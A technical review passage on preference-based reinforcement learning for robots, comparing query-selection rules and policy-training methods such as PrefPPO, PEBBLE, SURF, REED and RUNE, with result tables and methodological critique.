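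They fix this by drawing random pairs of clips from the latest trajectories, usually the last ten. Their PEBBLE baseline chose pairs by disagreement from the last 100. This change alone improved PEBBLE considerably on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run, and the clips it selected were much more probable under the current policy. In another test, drawing 20 or 50 per cent of the pairs from all stored trajectories made the results worse.

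The team's full method, QPA, also takes half of the experience in each policy update from the latest trajectories and cuts every answered pair into many shorter pairs with the same label. The table shows average final scores over five runs with an error-free simulated teacher, along with the score of SAC trained on the true reward.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
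| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

The gains on Walker-walk are far larger than the variation between runs. On Quadruped-walk, the scores varied so much (a standard deviation of about 300 for both methods) that five runs are too few to establish a difference.

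The advantage is much less clear for robot arms. Hu and colleagues report small gains on three Meta-world tasks, such as a success rate of 84 per cent against 80 for opening a door. On six Meta-world tasks in *SENIOR*, QPA and PEBBLE both averaged 53 per cent, and QPA did much worse on unlocking a door, with 28 per cent against 52. A possible but untested explanation is that an arm that hasn't yet found the door handle produces recent clips that are all failures, so older clips in which it touched the handle by accident may be worth asking about.

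Later researchers have tried to keep questions relevant without making them too narrow. *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also concentrates on behaviour near the current policy, but reports that actively encouraging diverse feedback makes each answer considerably more useful. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) selects clips by how likely the current policy is to produce them. This seems a better criterion than a clip's age, because an old clip may still be typical of the robot's behaviour and a recent one may contain a movement it will never repeat. The paper also warns that asking only about current behaviour gives overly local guidance, and that the learner can overfit to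 early answers and overestimate future reward. Its method counters this by selectively resetting the reward model and the network that estimates future reward.

PrefPPO keeps no old experience, so it doesn't have the problem that Hu and colleagues' method fixes. The questions could still cover too narrow a range of clips, and this risk may be greater for PrefPPO.

### Pairs that look different

*SENIOR* selects clips in which the robot arm clearly moves, and moves in different directions. A clip of an arm hovering in one place may have an uncertain reward, but a person has little to judge it by. The program works in three steps:

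1. It draws random pairs and estimates how densely the positions of the robot's hand cluster within each clip. A hand that stays in one place gives a high density.
2. It gives each pair a motion score, which is 1 divided by the sum of these densities over both clips, and keeps the top 30 per cent.
3. It finds the main direction of movement in each clip with principal component analysis and selects the pairs whose directions have the lowest cosine similarity.

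As published, the third step can treat two parallel movements as very different. Principal component analysis finds the line along which the hand moves but not its direction along that line, so the software may return either of two opposite arrows. Unless the program first makes each arrow point the way the hand moved, parallel movements can have a similarity of −1. The motion score can also rule out useful questions. A clip of a hand holding a handle correctly is easy to compare with one of a hand swinging past it, but the first clip's lack of motion lowers the pair's score.

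The researchers added their method to PEBBLE and to MRN, a successor to PEBBLE that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the learner's estimates of future reward fit the answers. With 250 or 1,000 queries per task, the method raised PEBBLE's average success rate from 53 to 86 per cent and MRN's from 54 to 97. It also rewards the robot for visiting unfamiliar places that resemble those in preferred clips, so these gains do not show the effect of selection alone. With the new selection rule but no exploration bonus, MRN beat its ordinary version, which selects by disagreement, on all six tasks. Selection contributed most when the arm had to lock a door, and exploration when it had to press a handle.

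The teacher was a program that made no errors, so these gains can't come from making the comparisons easier. The selected clips probably helped because a moving arm is more often doing something relevant to the task. The rule might do even better with human teachers, who should give fewer wrong answers when the pairs are clearer. Performance fell sharply on two tasks when the researchers made 10 per cent of the answers wrong.

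The same paper includes tests on a real UR5 robot arm. The team rebuilt four tasks in simulation, trained policies there, and ran each method's best policy 20 times per task on the real arm without further training.

| Method | Open door | Close door | Open box | Close box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 50% | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| MRN | 55% | 80% | 35% | 30% |
| QPA | 30% | 95% | 35% | 35% |
| SENIOR with MRN | 85% | 100% | 90% | 60% |

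SENIOR's policies transferred best to the real arm, but the experiment used only one chosen policy per method, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. It also doesn't show whether people find the selected pairs easier to compare, because nobody judged clips of the real arm.

### Several policies instead of one

All these rules choose among existing clips, which may differ very little if one policy made them all. A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, drives the same route whenever it faces the same scene. To get two different clips, the program has to change the scene, and the rater must then compare behaviour in two different situations.

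de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024), in *EnQuery*, solve this for a wheeled robot that drives past a person to reach a goal. They make four copies of a trained policy and continue training them with a penalty for choosing similar actions. The penalty weakens near the goal so that all four still arrive. They reach it in 91 per cent of attempts, compared with 94 for the original policy. The program then sends all four through the same scene, discards routes that collide or loop, and asks about two of the rest.

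The baseline drew random four-second segments from different scenes. In both cases, a simulated rater preferred the clip in which the robot's closest approach to the person was more distant. With fewer than 18 queries, the EnQuery reward model predicted unseen answers more accurately, but from 18 onwards the baseline did better. The policies trained on these rewards show a similar pattern:

| Method | Queries | Closest approach to the person | Reached the goal |
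|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 1.2 m | 94% |
| Random segments | 15 | 2.5 m | 94% |
| EnQuery | 15 | 3.2 m | 90% |
| Random segments | 60 | 2.7 m | 87% |
| EnQuery | 60 | 2.1 m | 92% |

EnQuery kept the greatest distance with 15 answers, but less with 60. De Heuvel and colleagues don't explain this drop. One possible cause is that the simulated rater judges a route by its single closest moment, whereas the reward model adds up rewards over the whole route and so can't represent that preference exactly. Comparing methods by number of queries also favours EnQuery, because its clips show entire routes. At the robot's top speed of half a metre per second, a ten-metre drive takes at least 20 seconds, five times as long as a baseline segment. A rater who watched the routes as ordinary video would spend more time on each answer.

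*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) keeps three policies throughout training. The first only maximises the learned reward. The other two earn a bonus when a discriminator network can identify which policy produced their behaviour, but only while their return under the learned reward is at least about 90 per cent of the first policy's. Each question compares clips from different policies. After every round of answers, the other two restart as copies of the first and train without the bonus for a while, so that they adapt to the new reward before they diverge again.

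For their main experiment, Driss and colleagues modified Lee and colleagues' Equal teacher so that it picks a clip at random, instead of declaring a tie, when two clips' returns differ by less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the larger return. With $\varepsilon = 0$, their method and QPA performed about equally well on four locomotion tasks. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their method scored about 750 on Walker-walk, against about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. The advantage appears only when clips with similar returns produce unreliable answers, which is strong evidence for the team's explanation that more distinct clips help by making answers more reliable. Real raters may confuse clips for other reasons, though, since two movements can earn the same reward and look very different.

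Results with very few answers are less consistent. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the three policies scored −211 after four answers, compared with −406 for QPA and −324 for PEBBLE. After ten answers, QPA was slightly ahead. In a maze, the three policies did worst after eight answers and best after 20. Driss and colleagues also show a case in which the first four answers led both methods to favour the wrong corner of the map. After 20 answers, QPA was still in that corner, while the three policies had found the way to the high-reward region. This is only one example, but it illustrates the narrow guidance that Heo and colleagues warn about.

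Training three policies takes more computation than training one. There is also a limit to how many policies are worth keeping, because a round of about ten questions can't cover the differences between many of them.

### Which rule to use

The choice depends mostly on the learner and on who answers the questions.

| Situation | Rule to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward made of a few known features | Information gain for single questions, greedy design for batches | A user study for information gain; only Cartpole with synthetic answers for the batch design |
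| Fewer than about 20 answers | Pairs from several policies | Simulated raters in navigation tasks, with mixed results |
| People comparing similar-looking clips | Pairs from several policies, or SENIOR's motion rule for robot arms | A simulated teacher that guesses on near-ties for the first; an error-free one for the second |
| Stored experience and a policy that changes fast | Random pairs from the latest trajectories | Clear gains on locomotion with an error-free teacher; little or none on arm tasks |
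| PrefPPO | Random pairs from the current batch, with near-duplicates removed | No direct test |

Asking about recent clips needs fewer resources than the other changes, since it uses one reward model and a smaller buffer. On locomotion tasks with an off-policy learner, it makes sense to try it before more elaborate methods. For an arm that rarely reaches the object, a longer window is safer, and Hu and colleagues used the latest 30 or 60 trajectories on their arm tasks.

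It is less clear which method to choose for human raters. The measured gains in the table all come from programs that answered according to a known reward, except in the user study of information gain, where the rewards were much simpler than a neural network. If enough computing power is available, using several policies is probably the better choice for people, because the advantage of this method grew as the simulated answers became less reliable. SENIOR's rule needs less computation and may suit people equally well, but its experiments don't show whether people would find its pairs easier to judge.

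## Training the policy with PrefPPO

The teacher's answers affect the robot only through the policy's training, and each refit of the reward model changes the reward that the policy is trained to maximize. PrefPPO handles these changes by using PPO, which learns only from new experience.

### Learning from a reward that keeps changing

Suppose a two-legged robot has learned to hop on one leg, and the reward model gives each hop 0.8 points. The teacher then prefers several clips of walking to clips of hopping, and the refitted model gives a hop only 0.2. A learner that stores its experience still has thousands of hops marked 0.8, and unless it updates them, it keeps training on the old rewards. PPO has already discarded those steps. If the robot hops again, the current model gives the new hop 0.2, and the next update makes hopping less likely.

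Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms because these had already succeeded in imitation learning, where the reward comes from a classifier that also changes throughout training. But they didn't test an off-policy alternative. PEBBLE scored much lower on Quadruped when it didn't recompute old rewards, which is the most direct evidence that using them does harm.

PPO still carries the policy and the value network over from one reward model to the next. The policy may have become very good at something that earns little reward under the new model. The value network, $V$, predicts how much reward the robot will collect from a given state onwards, and just after a refit it still predicts the old reward.

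### The clipped objective

PPO first works out how much better each action turned out than the value network expected. For a single step, the surprise is

$$\delta_t = \hat r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage $A_t$ of an action adds up the surprises that follow it, with less weight on later ones:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

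On Walker, PrefPPO uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.92$, so the weight halves about every seven steps. PPO then adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the action's likelihood under the updated policy divided by its likelihood when the robot took it. The clip range $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the simulated teacher's error rate) sets how far the ratio can move before PPO's objective stops increasing.

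With $\epsilon = 0.4$ and an action whose advantage is 2, the objective rises from 2 to 2.8 as the ratio rises from 1 to 1.4. It then stays flat, so making the action even more likely gains nothing. For an action with an advantage of −2, the objective improves until the ratio falls to 0.6. Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved the ratio in the wrong direction. If the second action has become 1.5 times as likely, the objective uses the unclipped value of −3 because it is lower than the clipped value of −2.8. The unclipped value still depends on the ratio, so PPO can undo the change.

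Clipping limits how much the policy learns from one batch of mistaken rewards. But the limit resets with every batch, so a ratio of 1.4 repeated over ten batches makes an action about 29 times as likely. Clipping slows the policy's response to a bad reward model, which gives the teacher time to correct the model if any queries are left.

### PrefPPO step by step

Lee and colleagues set out the whole procedure for B-Pref:

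1. **Explore (optional).** The policy trains for a while on a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, before anyone answers a query.
2. **Ask.** The program cuts candidate pairs from the robot's experience and sends the teacher those on which the reward models disagree most.
3. **Refit.** The three reward models train on all the answers so far.
4. **Act.** The current policy controls several copies of the robot at once, and the average of the reward models scores each step.
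5. **Update.** PPO computes the advantages and goes through the batch in small random portions, improving the policy with the clipped objective. The value network trains on the same batch.
6. **Discard.** The program empties the buffer and returns to step 4. After a fixed number of simulation steps it goes back to step 2 instead, until the budget runs out.

The pseudocode uses the same buffer for queries and policy updates, so emptying it would leave only recent clips for queries. But elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues describe choosing pairs from all the robot's experience. An implementation can do this by keeping old trajectories for queries while training PPO only on new ones.

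Step 6 has a large effect on the rest of the run. On the locomotion tasks, B-Pref uses up the budget in ten sessions, 32,000 steps apart (counted across all copies of the robot), so the last session comes about 320,000 steps into training. Merk and colleagues, who reused B-Pref's settings where they could, trained Walker for four million steps and list ten rounds of questions 16,000 steps apart. On that schedule, the teacher finishes after about 4 per cent of the run. The reward then stays fixed, so PPO's tolerance for a changing reward no longer helps, and the reward model gets no training data on gaits that the robot develops later.

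The 2017 schedule spread its queries out much more. PrefPPO needs more steps than PEBBLE, so it would probably benefit more from saving some queries for later. However, B-Pref tested different schedules only with PEBBLE.

### From TRPO to PrefPPO

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which trained the 2017 robots, limits the average change in the whole policy at each update. PPO's clipping is simpler and has a similar effect. Christiano and colleagues kept TRPO's usual settings except for the entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping actions random. TRPO normally explores enough because its policy narrows slowly, but if the reward changes, the policy may already have settled on behaviour that the next reward model scores badly. The team therefore set the bonus to 0.01, or 0.001 for the Swimmer robot.

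Lee and colleagues reimplemented the method with PPO for the PEBBLE experiments and called it Preference PPO. They used a clip range of 0.2 and 1,400 or 2,100 queries, spread over about 30 sessions. It performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward, but adding an exploration phase improved it on Quadruped and Walker. PPO keeps only the network weights from that phase, whereas PEBBLE can also reuse the experience.

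For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues made exploration standard, with 32,000 steps for PrefPPO and 10,000 for PEBBLE. They also added it to PPO trained on the true reward, and the B-Pref code includes scripts for running PPO with and without it. They doubled the clip range to 0.4 and, on Walker, increased each batch from 3,200 steps to 16,000. Scores for "Preference PPO" and "PrefPPO" therefore come from noticeably different versions of the method.

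Both 2021 versions set the entropy bonus to zero, which removes the only adjustment the 2017 team made for a changing reward. The exploration phase may partly replace the bonus, but only at the start of training.

These are B-Pref's main settings for PrefPPO:

| Setting | Walker and Quadruped | Meta-world arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Segment length | 50 steps | 25 steps |
| Feedback interval | 32,000 steps | 8,000 to 64,000, chosen per task |
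| Queries per session | 100 or 200 (a tenth of the budget) | 50 to 1,000, chosen per task |
| Clip range | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0003 |
| Policy network | 3 layers of 256 units | 3 layers of 256 units |
| Reward models | 3 networks, each with 3 layers of 256 units | The same |

Lee and colleagues report tuning every setting separately for each task, although many ended up with the same value across tasks. The number of robots simulated at once and the minibatch size differ between tasks, and Quadruped uses a slightly lower $\lambda$ than the others.

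This tuning is hard to repeat with human feedback. For the arm tasks, the team chose from four feedback intervals and five session sizes, or 20 combinations. Trying each combination once, with 1,000 human answers at four seconds each, would take about 22 hours. Without a true reward to score them, somebody would also have to judge the 20 policies by eye.

### Signs of trouble

The most serious failure is a learned reward that rises while the true return falls, which means the policy has found behaviour that the reward model overrates. On a benchmark, plotting both curves shows when this happens. On a new task, a person can compare clips of the latest policy with clips of an earlier one. If the person doesn't prefer the newer clips, more training on the same reward will probably make the policy worse. The learned-reward curve is a poor guide by itself because each refit of the reward model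 changes what the values mean. Scoring a fixed set of old trajectories with every new model shows how much of a jump in the curve comes from the model and how much from the robot's behaviour.

When exploration stops too early, the robot repeats one movement and the teacher sees nearly identical clips. PPO's policy usually outputs a bell curve for each motor command, and these curves narrow before the problem is visible in the videos. Merk and colleagues found that their simulated drones often got stuck after the first half of a flip. More answers about half-flips can't teach the reward model how to score a full flip, so it is better to first try an entropy bonus or a longer exploration phase. If the policy has already collapsed, restarting it with the current reward model may be quicker.

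A refit can also change the scale of the reward. If the average reward per step jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the correct values rise from about 10 to about 50, and the value network's estimates are about 40 too low. The advantages are unreliable until the network adjusts. Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages within each portion of the batch, which protects the policy from a uniform shift but doesn't correct the value network. Normalising the learned reward, as in the 2017 method, limits such jumps. B-Pref's cap on each network's output does less, since a jump from 0.1 to 0.5 stays within its limits of −1 and 1.

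If there are too few steps between refits, the policy hardly changes before the next session, so the teacher answers almost the same questions again and the value network's error never settles. On Walker, B-Pref's interval of 32,000 steps covers only two batches of 16,000, while the drone experiments allowed 32 batches between refits. The right interval depends on how quickly the behaviour changes, so it makes more sense to count policy updates than simulation steps. An interval that is too long brings back the first failure, because the policy has more time to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

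### REC: adding uncertainty to the reward

Merk and colleagues extended PrefPPO with Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), first published in 2025. The revised 2026 paper, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues), describes the method more fully and reports the same main scores. REC makes three changes to PrefPPO.

The first is to the predicted answer. At each time step, REC takes the mean of the ensemble's rewards and their standard deviation, or spread. It adds up the means over the clip, and combines the spreads by adding their squares and taking the square root. This gives each clip $\tau$ a total $m(\tau)$ and an uncertainty $s(\tau)$, and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first clip is

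$$P[\tau_1 \succ \tau_2] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m(\tau_1)-m(\tau_2)}{\sqrt{s(\tau_1)^2+s(\tau_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the clips last 64 steps and the first leads by 0.5 points. If the spread is 0.05 at every step, the probability is 0.81. If the spread is 0.2, it falls to 0.59. The Bradley-Terry model would give 0.62 in both cases because it ignores the spread.

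If the spread were zero, the formula would predict every answer with certainty, and one contradictory answer would produce an enormous loss. REC therefore adds a penalty that keeps the average spread close to 0.05.

The formula assumes that errors at different time steps are independent. This is doubtful, because a network that overrates one moment of a turn will probably overrate the rest of it. If the errors over the 64 steps were perfectly correlated, the uncertainty of each clip would be eight times as large, and the probability in the first example would be 0.54 instead of 0.81.

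The second change adds a random, non-negative bonus to the reward at each step, averaging about 0.8 times the spread of the reward models' predictions. This encourages the policy to try behaviour on which the models disagree. The third change tests every reward model on the new answers before each refit and restarts the worst one from random weights, so that the models don't all become alike.

The table shows the best average true return that each version reached during training, over three runs with 1,000 simulated answers.

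| Method | Walker-walk | Drone loops |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the hand-written reward | 931 ± 12 | 432 ± 191 |
| Preference PPO | 719 ± 9 | 239 ± 158 |
| With the new prediction formula | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| With the random bonus as well | 829 ± 56 | 154 ± 174 |
| With restarts as well (full REC) | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |

On the drone task, REC reached 88.4 per cent of the score of PPO with the hand-written reward, and Preference PPO reached 55.2 per cent. The gap of 143 points has a standard error of about 100, so it could easily be luck. Merk and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that they couldn't show statistical significance across all conditions, but the 2026 version doesn't include this caveat. The evidence from Walker is stronger, because the gap there is 96 points with a standard error of about 26.

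It is also unclear which change helps. Merk and colleagues credit the largest gains to the prediction formula and the random bonus, but on the drone task the average fell from 281 to 154 with the bonus. Only the full method did well there. With three runs and such large variation, the drone results can't show how much each part contributed.

The experiments also don't help to evaluate disagreement sampling, because there are conflicting descriptions of how the team chose pairs. According to the main text, each of three rules supplied a third of the pairs, but according to the settings table, half were chosen by disagreement and half at random. The 2025 paper also states that all the Walker runs used random pairs.

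Policies from all four training setups (PPO with the hand-written reward, Preference PPO, REC with simulated answers, and REC with human answers) then flew continuous loops on the real drone without further training. This shows that a policy trained on learned rewards can work on real hardware. Because the ordinary Preference PPO policy also completed the manoeuvre, the flights don't show an advantage for REC.

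A new table in the 2026 paper shows that the study's 60.7 per cent agreement figure measures how often the annotator's choices matched those of the hand-written reward. They matched on 561 of the 924 pairs that the annotator didn't call a tie, so the hand-written reward was a poor guide to this annotator's answers. Because only one person judged the clips, it is unknown how much of the mismatch reflects taste and how much reflects careless or inconsistent answers.

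### When PPO is a sensible choice

PPO makes most sense when simulation is fast. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes it as a common baseline for legged robots because it is simple to implement and works well with large batches of parallel simulation. The same paper cites earlier work that trained walking policies in minutes on a graphics card. *DAPPER* uses a variant of PPO for preference learning with parallel copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on a single graphics card. In such a setup, the main constraint is likely to be the teacher's time, at almost seven minutes for 100 queries.

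B-Pref's settings need to be adjusted for simulations of this size. With 4,000 robots running at once, 32,000 steps amount to eight steps per robot, which is too few for even one 50-step segment. The experimenter has to leave enough time between sessions for each robot to produce complete clips and for the policy to change.

PPO is also a reasonable starting point for checking that a reward-learning program works. The *Preference Comparisons* documentation page for the open-source library imitation includes an example that trains PPO on a pendulum task from 200 simulated answers.

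The case for PPO in parallel simulation may weaken as off-policy algorithms improve. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) is about making SAC perform well for legged robots, where PPO has been the usual choice. Discarding every batch, as PPO does, is also hard to justify when the simulator is slow or the robot is real.

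## Reusing old experience: PEBBLE and its successors

PrefPPO needs a lot of simulation because PPO discards its experience after each update. PEBBLE instead trains the policy with SAC, keeps all its experience, and recalculates the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. Some later methods extend PEBBLE to learn more from the same human answers, and others improve the robot's exploration. Only some of these additions depend on SAC.

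### Rescoring the store

SAC trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to predict the total reward that follows if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. For each stored step, the network learns to match the target

$$\hat r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma \bar V(s_{t+1})$$

where $\bar V$ estimates the value of the next state, using a slowly changing copy of the same network. The policy then moves towards actions with a high $Q$.

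Errors from outdated rewards add up over future steps, so a small error per step can become a large error in value. Suppose the reward for each step of hopping has dropped from 0.8 to 0.2 for the robot in the previous section. With $\gamma = 0.99$, hopping forever should now be worth $0.2/(1-0.99) = 20$. But if nine in ten of the stored hops still carry the old reward, the average reward is 0.74 and SAC values hopping at 74, so the robot keeps hopping even if walking is worth 60.

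PEBBLE avoids this by relabelling. After each refit, it runs every stored state and action through the new reward models and overwrites the old reward. The $Q$ network is still wrong at first, but it can relearn from the whole store without new simulation, whereas PPO's value network needs new experience. Relabelling also takes little compute. In the Walker runs with 1,400 queries, the store held only about 200,000 steps when the last answers arrived, and after that the reward stayed fixed.

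Relabelling updates the stored rewards to match the latest reward model, including any errors in that model. If the model overrates crawling, every stored crawl gets an inflated reward, and SAC may train the policy to crawl again after it had stopped. PPO is less prone to this because it trains only on data from the current policy.

### Exploring before the first query

Two clips of an untrained robot give the teacher little to compare, so Lee and colleagues have PEBBLE explore for 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes, before the first query. During this phase, the robot earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

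$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ among all the states in the store. The reward is −2.3 if that neighbour is 0.1 away, 0 if it is 1 away, and 2.3 if it is 10 away. The program then divides the rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation to keep their scale steady.

The formula comes from an estimate of entropy, which here measures how evenly the robot's states are spread out. Suppose the store holds $N$ states, each a list of $q$ numbers, and the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s$ is at distance $d$. A ball of radius $d$ around $s$ contains about $k$ states, and its volume is proportional to $d^q$, so the density of states near $s$ is roughly proportional to $k/(N d^q)$. Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the density. For each state, minus the logarithm of the estimated density is $q \log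 d$ plus terms that are the same for every state, so increasing the average of $\log d$ increases the estimated entropy.

Straight-line distance gives equal weight to every number in the state. A joint that spins unusually fast can therefore count as more novel than an unfamiliar posture, even though a person would learn more from the posture. The exploration phase produces varied clips, but nothing directs it towards differences that matter to the teacher.

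When the first answers arrive, PEBBLE relabels the exploration steps along with everything else, so they become ordinary training data for the policy. Later methods have kept the exploration phase. For example, *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) runs one before using its budget of 500 queries.

### The Quadruped ablation

Lee and colleagues tested relabelling and exploration by adding them one after the other on Quadruped, with 1,400 simulated answers and ten runs per version. Relabelling improved performance significantly. Adding exploration then sped up learning and raised the final score.

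The gain from relabelling is fairly easy to explain, since the two versions differ only in whether the stored rewards are up to date. The gain from exploration could have three sources. The teacher sees more varied clips, which should improve the reward model. The policy starts with some control over the robot's legs. And SAC gets 10,000 extra steps of varied experience to learn from. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to the varied clips, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from the other two.

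Exploration also helped Preference PPO. PPO can't train on the stored steps, so its improvement must have come from the clips or from the policy's head start. To separate these two effects, an experimenter could explore as usual, use the clips for the first queries, and then reset the policy to random weights.

### Inferring the missing answers

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) also trains the reward model on pairs of clips that the teacher never compared. If the model is confident about which clip the teacher would prefer, SURF treats that prediction as the teacher's answer and calls it a pseudo-label. The confidence threshold is 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.99 requires one clip's predicted total reward to be 4.6 points higher than the other's.

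SURF crops the clips before training on them. For each pair, it picks a random length and cuts a stretch of that length from each clip, starting at a random point. The pseudo-label comes from the full clips, where the model is confident, and the network has to predict it from the shorter ones, where it may be less confident. Without cropping, the pseudo-labels should have little effect, because a pair the model already predicts with 99 per cent confidence changes the network only slightly.

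Cropping also produces more training pairs from the teacher's own answers. If the program cuts two 50-step clips to the same length, anywhere from 45 to 50 steps, one answer yields 91 slightly different pairs. These carry much less information than 91 separate answers, but they teach the network that a small shift in time shouldn't change the preference. This assumption fails if the decisive moment comes at the edge of a clip. If a robot falls in the last three steps, cropping may remove the fall but keep the label that was based on it.

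On four of six Meta-world tasks, PEBBLE with SURF matched SAC trained on the true reward. It did so with 400 queries on the window-opening task, where PEBBLE alone did much worse with the same number. Park and colleagues say that PEBBLE needs 2,500 queries for this task, about six times as many. That figure comes from the original PEBBLE experiments, where 2,500 was the smallest budget listed, so PEBBLE may need fewer.

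On Walker with 100 queries, pseudo-labels helped even without cropping, perhaps because there are so many of them that small changes add up. Cropping helped with or without pseudo-labels, and using both worked best. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.95 made the results worse. The gain over PEBBLE was largest with only 50 or 100 queries, presumably because each answer then has to cover more of the robot's behaviour.

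SURF doesn't change how the policy is trained or the number of queries, so its advantage comes from better reward learning. But the simulated teacher in these tests made no errors. With a human teacher, a few wrong answers could lead the reward model to make high-confidence but wrong predictions about a type of movement, and pseudo-labels would then reinforce the mistake. Testing SURF with B-Pref's Mistake teacher would show how serious this problem is.

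### Features that predict the next state

Metcalf and colleagues also train the reward model on experience the teacher hasn't judged, but without guessing the teacher's answers. In their method, REED, the network first learns how the robot moves. Fifty answers about pairs of 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 steps, while the store of past experience may hold hundreds of thousands, each recording a state, an action and the next state.

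REED works in three steps:

1. One part of the network turns the state into a list of features, and another does the same for the action. The network then combines the two lists.
2. From the combined features, a simple layer predicts the features of the next state. This part trains on every step in the store.
3. Another simple layer turns the same combined features into a reward. This part trains on the teacher's answers.

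Two actions with similar outcomes should have similar features, so an answer about one also helps the reward model predict the reward for the other. This seems especially useful for a walking robot, because many combinations of motor torques produce nearly the same step.

The network can solve the prediction task trivially by giving every state the same features. Metcalf and colleagues tried two training losses. SimSiam only rewards a close match between the predicted and actual features. The contrastive loss requires the network to pick out the true next state from among others, which it can't do if they all have the same features. On both Meta-world tasks, the SimSiam version collapsed at every budget, while the contrastive version didn't.

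With 50 error-free answers and ten runs, the contrastive version of REED raised PEBBLE's normalised return from 0.21 to 0.62 on Walker, from 0.38 to 0.83 on Quadruped and from 0.35 to 0.70 on Cheetah. The benefit was less consistent for robot arms. With 10,000 answers, success relative to SAC rose from 0.28 to 0.47 on sweeping an object into a hole but stayed at about 0.65 on pressing a button. REED's gains, like SURF's, come from using old experience to train the reward model, which doesn't require an off-policy learner.

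### Training the reward through the value function

The usual loss measures how well the reward model predicts the teacher's answers. *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) also checks the $Q$ network that SAC learns from those rewards. If that network ranks the teacher's clips wrongly, the method changes the rewards.

To get a prediction from $Q$, the method compares the values of the first state and action in each clip:

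$$P_Q[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp Q(s^1_0,a^1_0)}{\exp Q(s^1_0,a^1_0) + \exp Q(s^2_0,a^2_0)}$$

Each update then proceeds as follows:

1. The program copies the $Q$ network and trains the copy for one step on stored experience, using the current learned rewards.
2. It measures how well the copy predicts the teacher's answers.
3. It works backwards through the training step to find how each reward affected those predictions, and adjusts the reward model to improve them.
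4. It trains the real $Q$ network and the policy on the adjusted rewards.

If raising $Q$ for a stored step would make the copy agree with more of the answers, the third step raises the reward for that stored step, even if it never appeared in a clip the teacher saw. The reward model also keeps training on the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which ties it directly to the answers.

Comparing first steps is the weak point, because the teacher judges what happened in the clip, while $Q$ estimates the total discounted reward the current policy would collect from there until the end of the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a steady reward, the first 50 steps account for about 40 per cent of that total. Suppose an arm starts a clip next to a door handle and then knocks against the frame. $Q$ may be high at the first step because the current policy would open the door from there, but the teacher may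 still prefer the other clip.

Liu and colleagues report that Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) beats PEBBLE and SURF when there are few answers, and that it learns a more accurate $Q$. They also prove that the updates settle down during training, under assumptions about the networks' smoothness, though this doesn't guarantee a good policy. In an independent comparison on the six arm tasks in *SENIOR*, MRN did barely better than PEBBLE. The extra check may help mainly when there are very few answers, or its advantage may depend on the tasks.

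### Rewarding disagreement

PEBBLE's exploration reward stops when the first answers arrive. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the robot exploring afterwards with a method called RUNE. At each step, the robot earns

$$\hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

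where the mean and standard deviation are those of the three reward models' outputs. Disagreement sampling can only ask about movements that the robot has already made. RUNE encourages the robot to make movements on which the models disagree, so that clips of them exist.

The bonus is small. If the three models give a step rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.24, so with $\beta_0 = 0.05$ the bonus is 0.012. It matters most where the mean rewards are nearly equal, such as when an arm has not yet found the object. The bonus also fades during training, at a rate set by $\rho$. The experiments used three values of $\rho$, which halve $\beta_t$ about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 training steps. After each refit, RUNE relabels both the means and the bonuses in the store.

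The table shows final success rates for the smaller query budget on each task, over five runs with an error-free teacher.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
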